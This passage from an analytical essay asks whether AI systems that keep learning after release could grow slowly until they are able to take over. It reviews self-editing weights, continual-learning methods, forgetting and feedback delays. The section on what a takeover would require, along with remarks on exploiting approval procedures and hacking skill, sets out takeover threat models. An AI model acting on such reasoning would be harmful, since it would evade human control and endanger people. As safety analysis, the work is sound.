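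Very few jobs have this advantage. A freight assistant that gets better at scheduling lorries does not get better at rewriting its own software. The model's weights also stayed the same, so much of the improvement probably came from making better use of ability it already had. And the score that rose was for programming, which the system had practised.

Letting an agent change its harness can also make the agent perform worse. In Chen and colleagues' tests with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Prime Agent, which refines a persistent harness, scored 70.8 on the memory tasks when frozen and 64.1 when evolving. Hermes had improved on the same tasks with the same model.

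*SIA*, a system from Hexo Labs, changes both the harness and the weights. According to The Daily Pac's *Hexo Labs Open-Sources SIA* (2026), one agent does the task, and a meta-agent and a feedback agent help run the loop that improves it. The system updates gpt-oss-120b, an open model, by training a small number of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. It needs a task description and a verifier that can check whether a result is right, but can then run without further human help. It therefore suits programming and mathematics, where results are easier to check, much better than settling a dispute with a customer.

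### Changing the weights

An earlier step in this direction was SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced in June 2025. According to The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes*, the model reads a passage and writes study notes on it, mostly statements that follow from the text. The system fine-tunes the model on these notes, then asks it questions about the passage without showing it the text. If the notes improved its answers, the system uses them as examples to train the model to write better notes.

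Qwen2.5-7B, a model of about 7 billion weights, scored around 33% without any adaptation. Training it directly on the passage barely changed the score, but training it on its own notes raised the score to 47%, a figure that Inc. Russia also gives. The notes therefore account for this substantial improvement in absorbing a text.

But the gains did not add up well. When the researchers applied a series of updates the model had written for itself, its performance on earlier tasks declined, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, according to El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025).

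In November 2026, another group at MIT, including Rikiya Takehi and Omar Khattab, gave OpenAI's leading model, GPT-6 Astra, direct access to the weights of a very small one, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra studied the small model's answers to practice problems and found that it kept getting stuck in loops without reaching an answer. Astra then changed 131,072 of the small model's roughly 800 million weights, without any training. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that its score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and from 21% to 62.3% on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions.

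Fixing one fault can raise scores on two such different tests without a gain in general ability. Before the change, 93% of answers on MATH-500 ran into the length limit, compared with 33.1% afterwards. A model that rarely finishes an answer will score badly on almost anything, so helping it finish improves many scores without teaching it any mathematics. The group checked this by trying the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely gets stuck, and found no meaningful improvement, because ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from one local fault. Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* also attributes the gain mainly to removing an existing fault, and notes that the group published complete logs, which should make the work easier to check.

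Two weeks later, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) described an experiment in which the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 edited its own weights. At the start of a session, the model received its graded answers to practice problems in mathematics. It could write Python code to read and change a copy of its weights, and could run itself up to 20 times to compare the edited copy with the original on the same problems. The software blocked all ordinary training methods. It then tested the edit on 256 problems that the model could not see, after which the model decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

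The team ran eight such sessions. The model withdrew in five and submitted an edit in three. The team then tested each submitted edit on 490 new problems, with eight answers per problem, and compared its score with the unedited model's 57.2%.

| Session | What the model did | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submitted an edit to 7 layers | 57.8% |
| 2 | Submitted an edit to the last layer | 61.3% |
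| 3 to 7 | Withdrew each time | 57.2% (unedited model) |
| 8 | Submitted an edit to 48 layers | 63.8% |

The gain in session 1 was small enough to be chance. The other two were well beyond it.

The paper's abstract describes accuracy that only rises over eight consecutive sessions, but every session started again from the original weights, so no improvement built on an earlier one. The sessions differed only in the random seed. Each submitted edit replaced the last one as the version in use, so the chart shows three separate attempts that happened to come out in ascending order. Three different results will fall in that order by chance one time in six. Fan and colleagues mention running a session on an already edited model as future work, which would show whether such gains add up.

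The edits mostly addressed the fault Astra had found in the smaller model. On one problem, the unedited model repeated a single sentence 549 times until it ran out of space. The best edit reduced the share of unfinished answers by 7.5 points, from 33.6% to 26.1%, while accuracy rose by 6.6 points. If nearly all of that gain came from finishing more answers, further edits of this kind could add at most about 26 more points, by eliminating the remaining unfinished answers.

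The experiment does support one part of the argument for slow growth. A moderately sized model found, tested and kept a useful change to its own weights in a few hours on a single graphics chip. The change did not increase the computation needed for each later answer. If the model could fix many weaknesses this way, one after another, the gains might become large.

Fan and colleagues also claim that the ability appears with scale, but the evidence is weaker. Given the same tools, the version with 2 billion weights made no edit, the version with 4 billion withdrew edits that had stopped it solving anything, and the version with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. But when all four sizes used the same answer length, the 27-billion model withdrew its edit too. It succeeded in a later session, where shorter answers left time for more tests, and gained 1.1 points.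 Nobody had published an independent replication by 26 November 2026, according to *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by The Rio Times' automated newsroom.

None of these experiments updated a model's weights based on use by real customers, but companies do make such updates. Besides frequently updating its Composer model, as described earlier, Cursor has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and it trains that model on whether users accept the suggestions. In September 2025 it reported that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and that the acceptance rate was 28% higher. This is a real gain for customers, but it shows only that the model fits this particular job better. A model can raise its acceptance rate just by learning when to make no suggestion, so the figure doesn't show whether the model became better at programming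 or at anything else.

### How long the runs were

The longest streams in EvoLink-Bench have 32 tasks, which a busy freight assistant would finish in a morning. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) builds an agent's memory from 200 tasks in ALFWorld and 400 in WebShop, then tests it on several thousand new tasks. At 100 tasks a day, those 600 tasks would take six days. The Darwin Gödel Machine had the longest run in which each version built on earlier ones, with 80 rounds, all in programming.

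Researchers often stop an agent's learning before they measure its effect. In *CHIME* (2026), for example, an agent builds up a memory over many tasks, and the memory stays fixed during the evaluation. This allows a clean comparison with an agent that has no memory, but it shows only the total gain up to that point. The argument for slow growth depends on whether the agent would keep improving with further use, and by how much.

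Short experiments are also bad at detecting slow learning. When Pham and colleagues evaluated the same playbook twice, the two scores sometimes differed by as much as 5 points. An agent that gained half a point a month would take ten months to improve by that much, but it would gain 60 points in ten years if the rate held. Larger tests can detect smaller changes, but Fan and colleagues needed 3,920 answers from each version of their model to detect the gain of 1.1 points, and the result was barely significant.

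A proper test of the argument would have to last at least a year and involve real work. The system would keep learning, with each update building on the last. A copy that learned nothing would do the same work for comparison, because changes in customers and tasks over a year can raise scores on their own. The test would also need several learning copies, since Pham and colleagues found that the same procedure can produce either a good playbook or a very bad one.

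Every month, the researchers would test all the copies on the job, on similar jobs elsewhere and on abilities the job never uses. If a freight assistant's scores in chemistry or software security rose month after month while the comparison copy's stayed level, that would be strong evidence for the kind of growth the argument depends on. If only its freight scores rose, and by less each month, the assistant would just be learning its job. None of the experiments described here came close to such a test.

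## How deep learning after release can go

An AI that learns slowly could keep learning for decades without learning anything hard. The freight assistant might learn the closing time of every depot in Europe and still be no better at understanding an unfamiliar science than when it was released. If learning after release always stays that shallow, extra years and extra copies won't make an AI transformative or able to take over, unless shallow learning is enough for that.

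### Inventing new fields

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, has proposed a demanding test of how deeply an AI can learn. An AI would pass if, given enough time and no human input, it could invent new fields of knowledge and then further fields that built on those, much as people did between 30,000 BC and today without outside teaching. Byrnes calls this open-ended continual learning and believes that language models can't do it.

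In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes imagines sealing off what Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" for the equivalent of 100 years. Real geniuses would emerge with new sciences and new schools of philosophy. Amodei seems to think it at least possible that longer context windows alone would let language models learn at that level, but Byrnes thinks they definitely wouldn't. He allows that future models might match what human geniuses could do in a minute, because people can't build many new concepts in that time either.

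Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose a developer trains a model only on text that doesn't draw in any way on linear algebra, the branch of mathematics that deals with matrices, and then puts several linear algebra textbooks into the model's context window. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that the books don't directly cover, or develop the subject further.

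Byrnes's argument depends on how a language model produces text. It writes one small piece, called a token, at a time, and for each token it runs its input through a fixed number of layers, each working on the previous layer's output. To understand eigenvectors, a reader first has to understand multiplying by a matrix, and before that, what a matrix is. Byrnes argues that these steps must happen in order, so a model that has never encountered any of the concepts runs out of layers before it reaches eigenvectors. It can write notes, but its weights don't change, so at the next token it has to work out the textbooks and its own notes from scratch. A student's brain changes as she studies the same books, so after a few weeks she starts to understand sentences that used to be gibberish to her.

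A commenter called Alex replied that writing gets around the limit on layers. The model can write down what its last layer has computed, and its first layer can then start from that text. It could write several explanations of a matrix, identify which ones fail, and learn through training to write explanations that work for it. Byrnes answered that such an explanation is just another textbook page, and that no text could explain eigenvectors, in one pass through the layers, to a model that has never seen linear algebra.

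That is a claim about every possible text, and nobody has done the experiment. Byrnes gives good reasons to expect notes to carry new concepts very inefficiently, but he doesn't show that they can't carry any. He also points out that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, that models often fail in unusual private codebases, and that mathematicians seemed to agree in early 2026 that models had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. The last point could go out of date quickly. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen says he thinks models have recently appeared to reach new insights, though a mathematician may still learn a new area more efficiently.

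Byrnes also doesn't think developers can get around the problem by training a model to imitate a learner. He argues that a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying an introductory subject, but can't imitate the learning itself, at least not in a way that would carry over to years spent building a new field. In practice, the only way to find out what millions of learning steps produce is to run them and actually change the weights. One commenter reported that a small network imitated 50 steps of a simple learning algorithm and then kept learning to step 100. This is some evidence that imitating a learner isn't always impossible, but the task was far simpler and shorter than a career in research.

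Byrnes's fallback position is that if language models can pass his test after all, they would need a great many weight updates. If a model starts with 100 units of training data and adds 10 units of its own discoveries every year, half of its training data is new after 10 years and nine-tenths is new after 90. The updates would also need some outside check on what is true, or the model would train on its own mistakes. When a commenter mentioned a recent system that made progress in mathematics by having software check its proofs, Byrnes replied that people did mathematics long before such software existed.

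He expects somebody to invent an algorithm for this kind of learning sooner or later, and he doesn't conclude that language models can never become superintelligent. So his objection applies most strongly to a frozen language model that keeps adding to its notes. If he is right, that system could run for a century and still depend on the concepts it had at release.

### Adapting to a job and gaining a deep skill

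Vladimir Nesov also distinguishes shallow learning from deep learning, but he defines them differently. Training on large amounts of text, he says, gives a model general but shallow intelligence. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, gives deep and creative intelligence in one narrow skill. Developers now apply reinforcement learning to models already trained on text, and it works well for a wide variety of narrow skills, but people still choose those skills by hand before release.

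Nesov expects that the first products with continual learning might only adapt each copy to its current situation or job. They could be worth much more than earlier models and displace many more workers, without posing a notably greater threat of extinction or loss of human control. The freight assistant would learn which Rotterdam clerk answers the phone, but it wouldn't become a brilliant negotiator. To become one, it would need to practise negotiating many thousands of times, with a way to measure its success and updates to its weights.

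Nesov makes an exception for AIs that automatically use reinforcement learning to add new skills to themselves. He also limits the claim to roughly 2026 to 2028, because he expects that by about 2029 to 2031 much more computing power will make other methods possible. One reply objected that continual learning would dramatically increase the length of the tasks AIs can complete, which sounds dangerous in itself. Nesov answered that this still wouldn't bring AGI within those years. He may be right, but even shallow knowledge of certain institutions can be dangerous. An assistant that has spent two years learning how a power company's staff approve software changes could use that knowledge in an attack, even if its general intelligence hasn't improved.

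An AI that practised breaking into computers until it did so better than any person would have a deep skill by Nesov's standard, but it would fail Byrnes's test because it would not have invented a new field. Such a skill seems more directly useful for a takeover than a new school of philosophy would be.

### What notes can carry

Patel's example of saxophone students who leave notes for one another, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, shows the limits of learning from notes. Suppose the first student bites the mouthpiece too hard, gets a squeak, and writes this down. The second knows from the note to relax her jaw, but not by how much, because the right pressure depends on what she hears and feels as she plays. By the five-hundredth student, the notes might include a fingering chart, a list of common faults and good advice on breathing. That student will probably get a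 decent sound much sooner than the first did, but she still won't get through a fast tune, because she has to adjust her breath, lips and fingers together, much faster than she can look anything up.

Notes work well for fixed procedures, warnings, and facts the reader can use immediately, such as which keys to press for B flat or which shop sells reeds. They work badly for fine adjustments and for judgements that depend on many weak signs at once, such as an experienced dispatcher's sense that a customer is about to cancel. They also work badly for concepts that make sense only in terms of other unfamiliar concepts. Byrnes illustrates this with Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC who has a database of 1,000 textbooks and has to invent a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Grog looks up a safety rule for pulsed lasers and doesn't know what a laser is. He would have to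 study for years before the database was much use to him.

How much notes help therefore depends on who reads them. If Patel's students were professional clarinettists, the same notes would help them far more, because they would already have trained their breath and fingers and would mainly need to know how a saxophone differs from a clarinet. A language model already has the background for most office work, as the clarinettists do for the saxophone, but in a field that nobody has invented yet it would be like Grog. This may be why stored notes and saved skills raised an agent's scores on practised kinds of task in the experiments described earlier. Those tasks included coding and data analysis, which language models already know a lot about.

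The usual comparison between amnesia and an AI with a frozen model and a notes file is slightly misleading. Samuel Knoche points out in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that people with anterograde amnesia can still improve at motor skills, such as tracing a shape in a mirror, without remembering that they practised. The AI has the opposite problem, because it can keep a perfect record of its practice and still not improve.

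### Whether text is enough for most work

HunterJay, writing on LessWrong, thinks most practical work doesn't need anything deeper than notes. In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, he proposes that a model should finish each task by writing short memories and detailed documentation of what it did and learned. The memories, such as a company's preference for German, stay in the context window permanently, while later sessions can look up the documentation.

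He gives a deliberately cautious estimate of how long this could last. He assumes a context window of a million tokens and reserves half of it for the current task, which leaves 500,000 tokens for memories. A model that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each would fill that space in 50 days. If it wrote only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which can compress the old memories and continue from them.

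HunterJay suspects that such systems work poorly now because writing good notes is hard. The model has to guess what a fresh copy won't know and how that copy will react to the note. He suggests training this skill directly. After a model writes its notes, new copies would use them on the same task, similar tasks and quite different ones. The reward would be based on how well all the copies did, with a penalty for length. The different tasks matter because a copy also has to learn when to ignore a note. He had not tested this method.

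If he is right, slow learners could become very useful without weight updates. But he also says that real gains in intelligence would come only with the next generation of models. The freight assistant would have more and better information each month, though it would get no better at working out things nobody had told it until the developer replaced the model. His proposal therefore doesn't answer Byrnes well, although it is a good answer to people who doubt that continual learning will be useful. A series of models could still become dangerous, but mostly because the developer kept training better ones.

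### Whether learning in the weights is close

Knoche is more optimistic about weight updates. He thinks learning within the context window probably recombines ideas a model already has, whereas weight updates might form new abstractions. He uses "overhang" to mean the possibility that the techniques for a large jump in ability already exist and developers have yet to scale them up.

Knoche relies mainly on two designs from Google researchers. Titans has a separate memory module that changes its own weights during use. Surprising text triggers a small update that stores it, and older material gradually fades. After extra training for the test, Titans stayed above 90% accuracy on questions that required combining facts scattered through a million tokens of text.

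Hope, a later design, has blocks of weights that update at different rates. Fast blocks take in new material quickly, and what they learn can gradually influence the slower, more stable blocks. In one experiment, models had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few speakers. Models using ordinary in-context learning lost much of their Manchu when Kalamang was added. A version with three levels of these blocks nearly matched the scores it would have reached by learning each language alone.

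These results address forgetting much better than they address depth. Finding facts in a long text is useful but doesn't require inventing a concept. Learning an unfamiliar language is closer to what Byrnes has in mind, though a textbook for a human language still describes things the model already knows about, such as verbs and word order. The models were also small. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and the largest built entirely on the Hope design had 1.3 billion, although the researchers also adapted an existing model with 8 billion. Knoche himself says it is unclear whether the methods will scale.

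A commenter on Knoche's post thinks the main thing missing is suitable training data. Models learn from books, documents and snippets joined together, and hardly any of this text shows somebody failing, getting feedback and improving over a long period. On this view, Titans might already be capable of crude continual learning, but nobody would know because nobody has trained it on examples of continual learning.

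Lampinen thinks researchers worried too much about forgetting because they experimented on small models. Large language models go through several very different stages of training, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Larger models forget less, partly because learning one task interferes less with the weights that matter for another.

He finds that current models are weakest at cumulative learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may then understand some of the earlier ones better. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, but still can't reliably learn a new field as efficiently as that experience might suggest. The argument for slow growth depends on learning that compounds in this way, so his diagnosis is a serious problem for it.

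Lampinen sees two possibilities. Researchers may already have all the methods they need. A system could then write notes and inferences, retrieve them when needed, and later train on them to store them in its weights. The main obstacle would be cost, which is falling as smaller models become more capable. Alternatively, researchers may have to remove the sharp boundary between what a model learns within its context and what it learns in its weights. Brains have no such boundary, since connections between neurons change over periods ranging from milliseconds to a lifetime.

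Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed would go further. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they describe a "big world hypothesis", which is that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's understanding of it is always approximate and in need of updating. Sutton estimates that language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm he and Javed call continual backprop.

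Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, so they have a stake in this being possible. If they are right about forgetting, they have solved the part of the problem that Lampinen considers less serious, but their agents may still be unable to build one concept on another.

### From shallow learning to strong learning

Even if the first systems learn only shallowly, they might lead to ones that learn more deeply. One forum commenter calls learning that merely extends the context window a possible "gateway technology". It could improve in small steps until it becomes strong continual learning, without anyone having to decide to build something dangerous.

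Shallow learning might lead to deep learning. A company that sells shallow learning has to store what each copy learns, collect feedback and find out which lessons helped. It would end up with long records of AI systems failing, being corrected and improving, which is much of the data that Knoche's commenter found missing. HunterJay describes how the methods might also converge. If the gap between models shrank from 50 days to an hour, and memories kept getting denser, passing notes from one model to the next would work much like learning in the weights.

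Byrnes would probably reply that frequent updates don't help if nothing in them is new. He believes a closed group of language models can't come up with useful new concepts and train them into their own weights, however often they try. Deployed systems aren't closed, though, and outside feedback might supply some of what the models can't generate themselves.

The gateway claim is more convincing as a forecast about the industry than about any one system. If human researchers use records from shallow learners to design a better learning algorithm, they have made a new product with new abilities, and the old assistants learn no more deeply than before. The claim would support slow growth in the strict sense only if the shallow systems found and installed the better algorithm themselves, or got it through updates so routine that nobody treated it as a new design.

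### What a takeover would require

An AI might not need to invent new sciences to take over, though doing so might help. People who carried out successful coups generally didn't invent anything. They knew which officers would obey them, which buildings to occupy and how quickly the other side would respond. In a world that relies on computers, an AI might need similar knowledge about networks and approval procedures, and the ability to make and carry out long plans without serious mistakes.

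An AI might become much more dangerous just by learning to make fewer errors in things it already knows how to do. Suppose a plan has 200 steps and fails if any step fails. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the whole plan about 13% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds about 82% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because real plans have more room for recovery and their steps don't fail independently.

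Alex made a related point to Byrnes, arguing that AI research still has many fairly easy improvements to find, and that these rely on fields such as statistics and machine learning whose concepts are already well developed. An AI might therefore automate that research without being able to invent anything as new as linear algebra once was. The commenter who described the gateway thinks that AGIs built with present methods would be in an excellent position to take over with no continual learning at all, in which case a limit on how deeply they learn after release would not be an obstacle.

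It is harder to judge whether an AI would need new concepts to keep control. People resisting it would think of new defences, and an AI limited to its old concepts could fall behind, especially if other AIs were helping the resistance. Sutton and Javed's picture of the world suggests that any fixed understanding goes out of date. But governments have stayed in power for decades without inventing new fields, so an AI with enough computers, weapons and informants might keep control with existing knowledge. It would still have to learn about its opponents' changing plans, but that is more like learning a job than inventing a new field.

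What transformative AI requires depends on which of Karnofsky's descriptions applies. An AI could meet the one about jobs and wages without developing new fields, but doing everything human scientists do to develop a revolutionary technology would probably require more of what Byrnes asks for.

### Which views leave the slow route open

If Byrnes is right about language models, and if a takeover requires inventing new fields, a language model can't become able to take over through slow learning, no matter how many copies pool what they learn. Some other kind of AI might still become able to, but Byrnes expects that kind to take off suddenly.

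If a takeover requires only existing knowledge, good planning and high reliability, Byrnes can be completely right and an AI that learns slowly after release could still take over. If better notes can supply the planning and reliability, even systems with frozen weights are a concern. If Nesov is right that deep skill comes from reinforcement learning, the main concern is systems that update their weights according to results, especially any that choose their own practice tasks. Nesov's view seems more likely, because a note telling an AI to plan carefully probably doesn't give it the skill to do so, just as a note telling a saxophonist to relax her jaw doesn't teach her how.

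If Knoche's optimism about weight updates is right, an AI that learns slowly after release could still become able to take over even if that required new concepts, provided that the updates brought cumulative learning as well as better memory. But an AI that learned that well might not keep learning slowly. A takeover by a slow learner is most plausible if weight updates can build real skill, each update adds only a little, and a takeover needs no new science.

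## What sets the speed of growth

An AI that learns slowly might become dangerous in two years or in two hundred, or it might stop improving long before it becomes dangerous. Its speed depends on how much experience it gets, how much it learns from each attempt, how long it waits for results, how much it forgets, and how well copies share what they learn. It also depends on what it costs to change and run its weights, what its developer allows, and how soon a newer model replaces it. Running more copies brings in more experience but doesn't make results arrive sooner.

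### Experience and what it teaches

A popular product gets plenty of experience. Cursor's Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. A freight assistant that dealt with 100 bookings a day would need about 11,000 years to reach 400 million, while 10,000 copies of it would need about 400 days. Extra copies can therefore make up for a shortage of experience, although each one probably adds less than the last.

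But a model may learn very little from an attempt. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In ordinary training, a model predicts the next token of a text and then sees the real one. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that the model still gets about 3 bits from each token late in that training. In reinforcement learning on a task that the model either passes or fails, it gets at most one bit from the whole attempt. Attempts at hard mathematics problems can exceed 10,000 tokens, which leaves less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. Attempts at software tasks that take a person an hour and a half may run to a million tokens, which leaves at most a millionth of a bit per token.

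A pass/fail verdict gives a model a full bit of information only if the model succeeds about half the time. By the standard formula, the average falls to 0.08 bits per verdict for an assistant that succeeds 99% of the time, and to about 0.01 for one that succeeds 99.9% of the time. An AI that would become dangerous by making fewer errors in things it can already do would therefore need more attempts for each further gain in reliability. Running more copies can supply those attempts if the tasks are short.

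These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and they treat all information as equally useful. The same essay points out that knowing whether you succeeded is nearly always useful, unlike the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

Feedback can also include the correct actions, not only whether an attempt succeeded. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. The agent ran on Mistral Large, with frozen weights, and attempted each task four times. Without notes from earlier attempts, it succeeded 6.4% of the time. It succeeded 10.3% of the time when it could write notes after learning only whether it had succeeded, and 17.0% when it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system they tested, and they ran each condition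 only once, but corrections also helped a second model.

Richer feedback can also speed up weight updates. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model rereads its attempt alongside feedback such as an error message. Training then moves the model towards the tokens it would have been more likely to produce if it had seen the feedback first. On programming problems, a model with 8 billion weights needed a quarter as many attempts to reach the same accuracy as it did when trained on pass-or-fail verdicts. That reduction is large, but much smaller than the difference in information between a one-bit verdict and a whole error message might suggest.

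Learning from results may also bring diminishing returns. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord calculates from OpenAI's benchmark results that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times as much computing to match the gain from using 100 times as much computing per answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the data are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI trained the models behind those results. Both discuss training before release, but a deployed system that updates its weights from results would use the same basic method.

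### Waiting for results

Cursor can update its models quickly because programmers react quickly. Cursor reported needing 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect data for the next training step. For Composer, its coding agent, the whole cycle takes about five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users currently give feedback within an hour of a suggested edit. As agents take on longer jobs, the team expects people to check on them only every few hours or less often. There should then be less feedback, but each piece should be clearer because it will concern a finished job.

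Users' reactions are a noisy guide to quality, so Jackson and colleagues need large batches of them before they see progress. More copies of the AI fill a batch sooner but can't shorten the wait for a result.

Suppose the freight assistant sets prices for one-year contracts. It finds out in December whether the prices it chose in January made money. Ten thousand copies would get ten thousand results that December, enough to compare many ways of setting prices. But if the assistant uses those results to develop a new method, it has to wait another year to find out whether the method works, so it gets ten rounds of learning in ten years, however many copies there are.

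Early signs can shorten the wait. A customer's complaint in February gives the assistant some evidence about the January price, though customers also complain about prices that are good for the company. A developer could simulate the market instead, but the assistant would learn any mistakes in the simulation. Jackson and colleagues find it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer.

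How long an agent waits to find out whether it succeeded affects which of its abilities can grow fastest. An agent looking for security holes in software often knows within minutes whether it has got in, while one trying to win the trust of a government department may wait years. So a slow learner could become very good at breaking into computers while remaining inexperienced at holding on to power.

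### Forgetting and losing the ability to learn

*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) says that whenever a system stores experience in its weights, it has to choose what to store, deal with the effects on what it already does, and preserve its ability to learn later.

Weight updates cause forgetting because the same weights serve many tasks, so an adjustment for one task can move a weight away from the value another task needs. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes how experiments soon contradicted the hope of some researchers in the 1980s that many small adjustments would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. A network that trains on one task and then another can lose the first very quickly, yet the same network learns both if it alternates between them. The network therefore has room for both tasks, and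 the forgetting comes from the order in which it learns them.

Mixing old material into each update can reduce forgetting, but it takes more computing as the old material accumulates. Companies often retrain the whole network from scratch instead. Making the weights harder to change also reduces forgetting, but then the network has more trouble learning anything new.

Some of what a model seems to have forgotten may still be there. Lampinen notes in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that the inner layers often preserve knowledge of an earlier task, so retraining the output layers can recover it fairly easily. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method from Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni at Google Research that gives a model a regular "sleep" phase, in which it moves recent learning into previously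 unused parts of the network, then practises on examples it has generated itself. In tests where the model learned new languages one after another, it forgot almost nothing of the earlier ones, but these tests covered only a few languages, far less than a model would have to learn over ten years of daily updates.

A model that forgets nothing can still lose the ability to learn more, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested for this in models of 5 million to 314 million weights. The researchers trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle many times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it improved, and discarded it. In most of the models, training on the other languages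 at first made Vietnamese easier to learn, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly.

Larger models lasted longer. The team fitted the formula

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.83,

where *P* is the number of weights and *T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before learning starts to slow. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the slowdown by a factor of about 1.8. The formula puts it at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. The count starts at the beginning of training, so a 7-billion-weight model that had already trained on 9 trillion tokens would be slowing down by the day of its release.

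That prediction goes far beyond the sizes the team tested, and the measured slowdown was small enough that ordinary differences between languages sometimes hid it. Lampinen also mentions an argument that loss of plasticity comes from switching tasks abruptly, which might not happen in real use. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found loss of plasticity in three small models even when they mixed all eight languages together. If they are right, a central model that trains on the pooled experience of ten thousand copies will use up its capacity to learn much sooner than a model that learns from one copy.

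### How well copies share what they learn

A shared store of lessons, however good, helps only the copies that consult it. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had frozen models play games over many rounds. After each round, a model revised its saved notes and programs, and later copies started with them. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote a chess engine, and later copies improved it after specific defeats. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna also had saved material, but in chess it used none of it in about 98% of the decisions where some was relevant. The models that used their material most, including Fable 5, failed to use any in only 2% to 6% of such decisions.

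Copies may also learn things that don't help each other. In Tablan and colleagues' bank tests, every task used the same store, and the agent tried all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so by the later tasks the store held lessons from most of the earlier ones. Yet the agent's first attempts went no better than those of an agent with no notes. Tablan and colleagues suspect this is because each task depended on its own decisive rule. Ten thousand freight assistants that use the same ports would have more lessons in common, but a fleet spread across many industries might resemble the bank tests.

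Combining separately updated weights is harder still. If two copies have moved the same weight in opposite directions, averaging the changes can erase what both copies learned. The developer can instead train one model on records from every copy. This avoids averaging but brings back the problem of forgetting. Adding copies makes it more valuable to pool what they learn well, but doesn't make the pooling easier.

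### What it costs to change and run the weights

A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token. One reading can serve thousands of users who share the same weights, but if every user has different weights, the chip has to do nearly the same amount of reading for each of them. This is why Patel estimates in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that personal weights would take a hundred times as much computing. If prices rose in proportion, a company that paid $1,000 a month for the shared model could pay $100,000 a month for its own version.

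Patel's estimate assumes that learning about one company requires changes throughout the weights. A developer could instead keep the shared weights unchanged and give each customer a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. This should be much cheaper, though the model may not be able to learn as much this way. Running more copies lowers the cost per copy only if the copies use the same weights, so large changes to weights will probably happen in models that many people share.

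Making an update also costs money, and a bad one can be hard to undo. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that repeated fine-tuning needs a lot of computing and lacks a reliable way to roll back errors. Deleting one bad note is much easier than undoing a bad update, because a developer who returns to last month's weights loses everything else the system learned during the month.

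### What the developer allows

Each update should also be tested before customers receive it. Checking an entire large model for forgetting takes too much computing to repeat after every change, according to *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, a report by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues on a seminar of 23 researchers. A developer therefore has to test less thoroughly or update less often. Cursor fits its tests into Composer's five-hour cycle and releases a new version only if they show no significant regressions. If another developer spent four weeks on safety tests and tested one version at a time, it could release about 13 updates a year, however many copies of the model were collecting experience.

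The developer can also limit learning directly. It can exclude some kinds of experience, such as work on computer security, cap how far the weights move in one update, or switch learning off. These limits are easier to change than a model's tendency to forget, so the developer could quickly drop them if a competitor's product started learning faster.

### A simple model of forgetting and replacement

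The following calculation is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the numbers it needs. Like the freight assistant that forgot 2% of its lessons a week, a system that gains *g* units of useful learning a month and loses a share *f* of its stock levels off, at *g*/*f*. Starting from nothing, the stock after *n* months is

(*g*/*f*) × (1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*).

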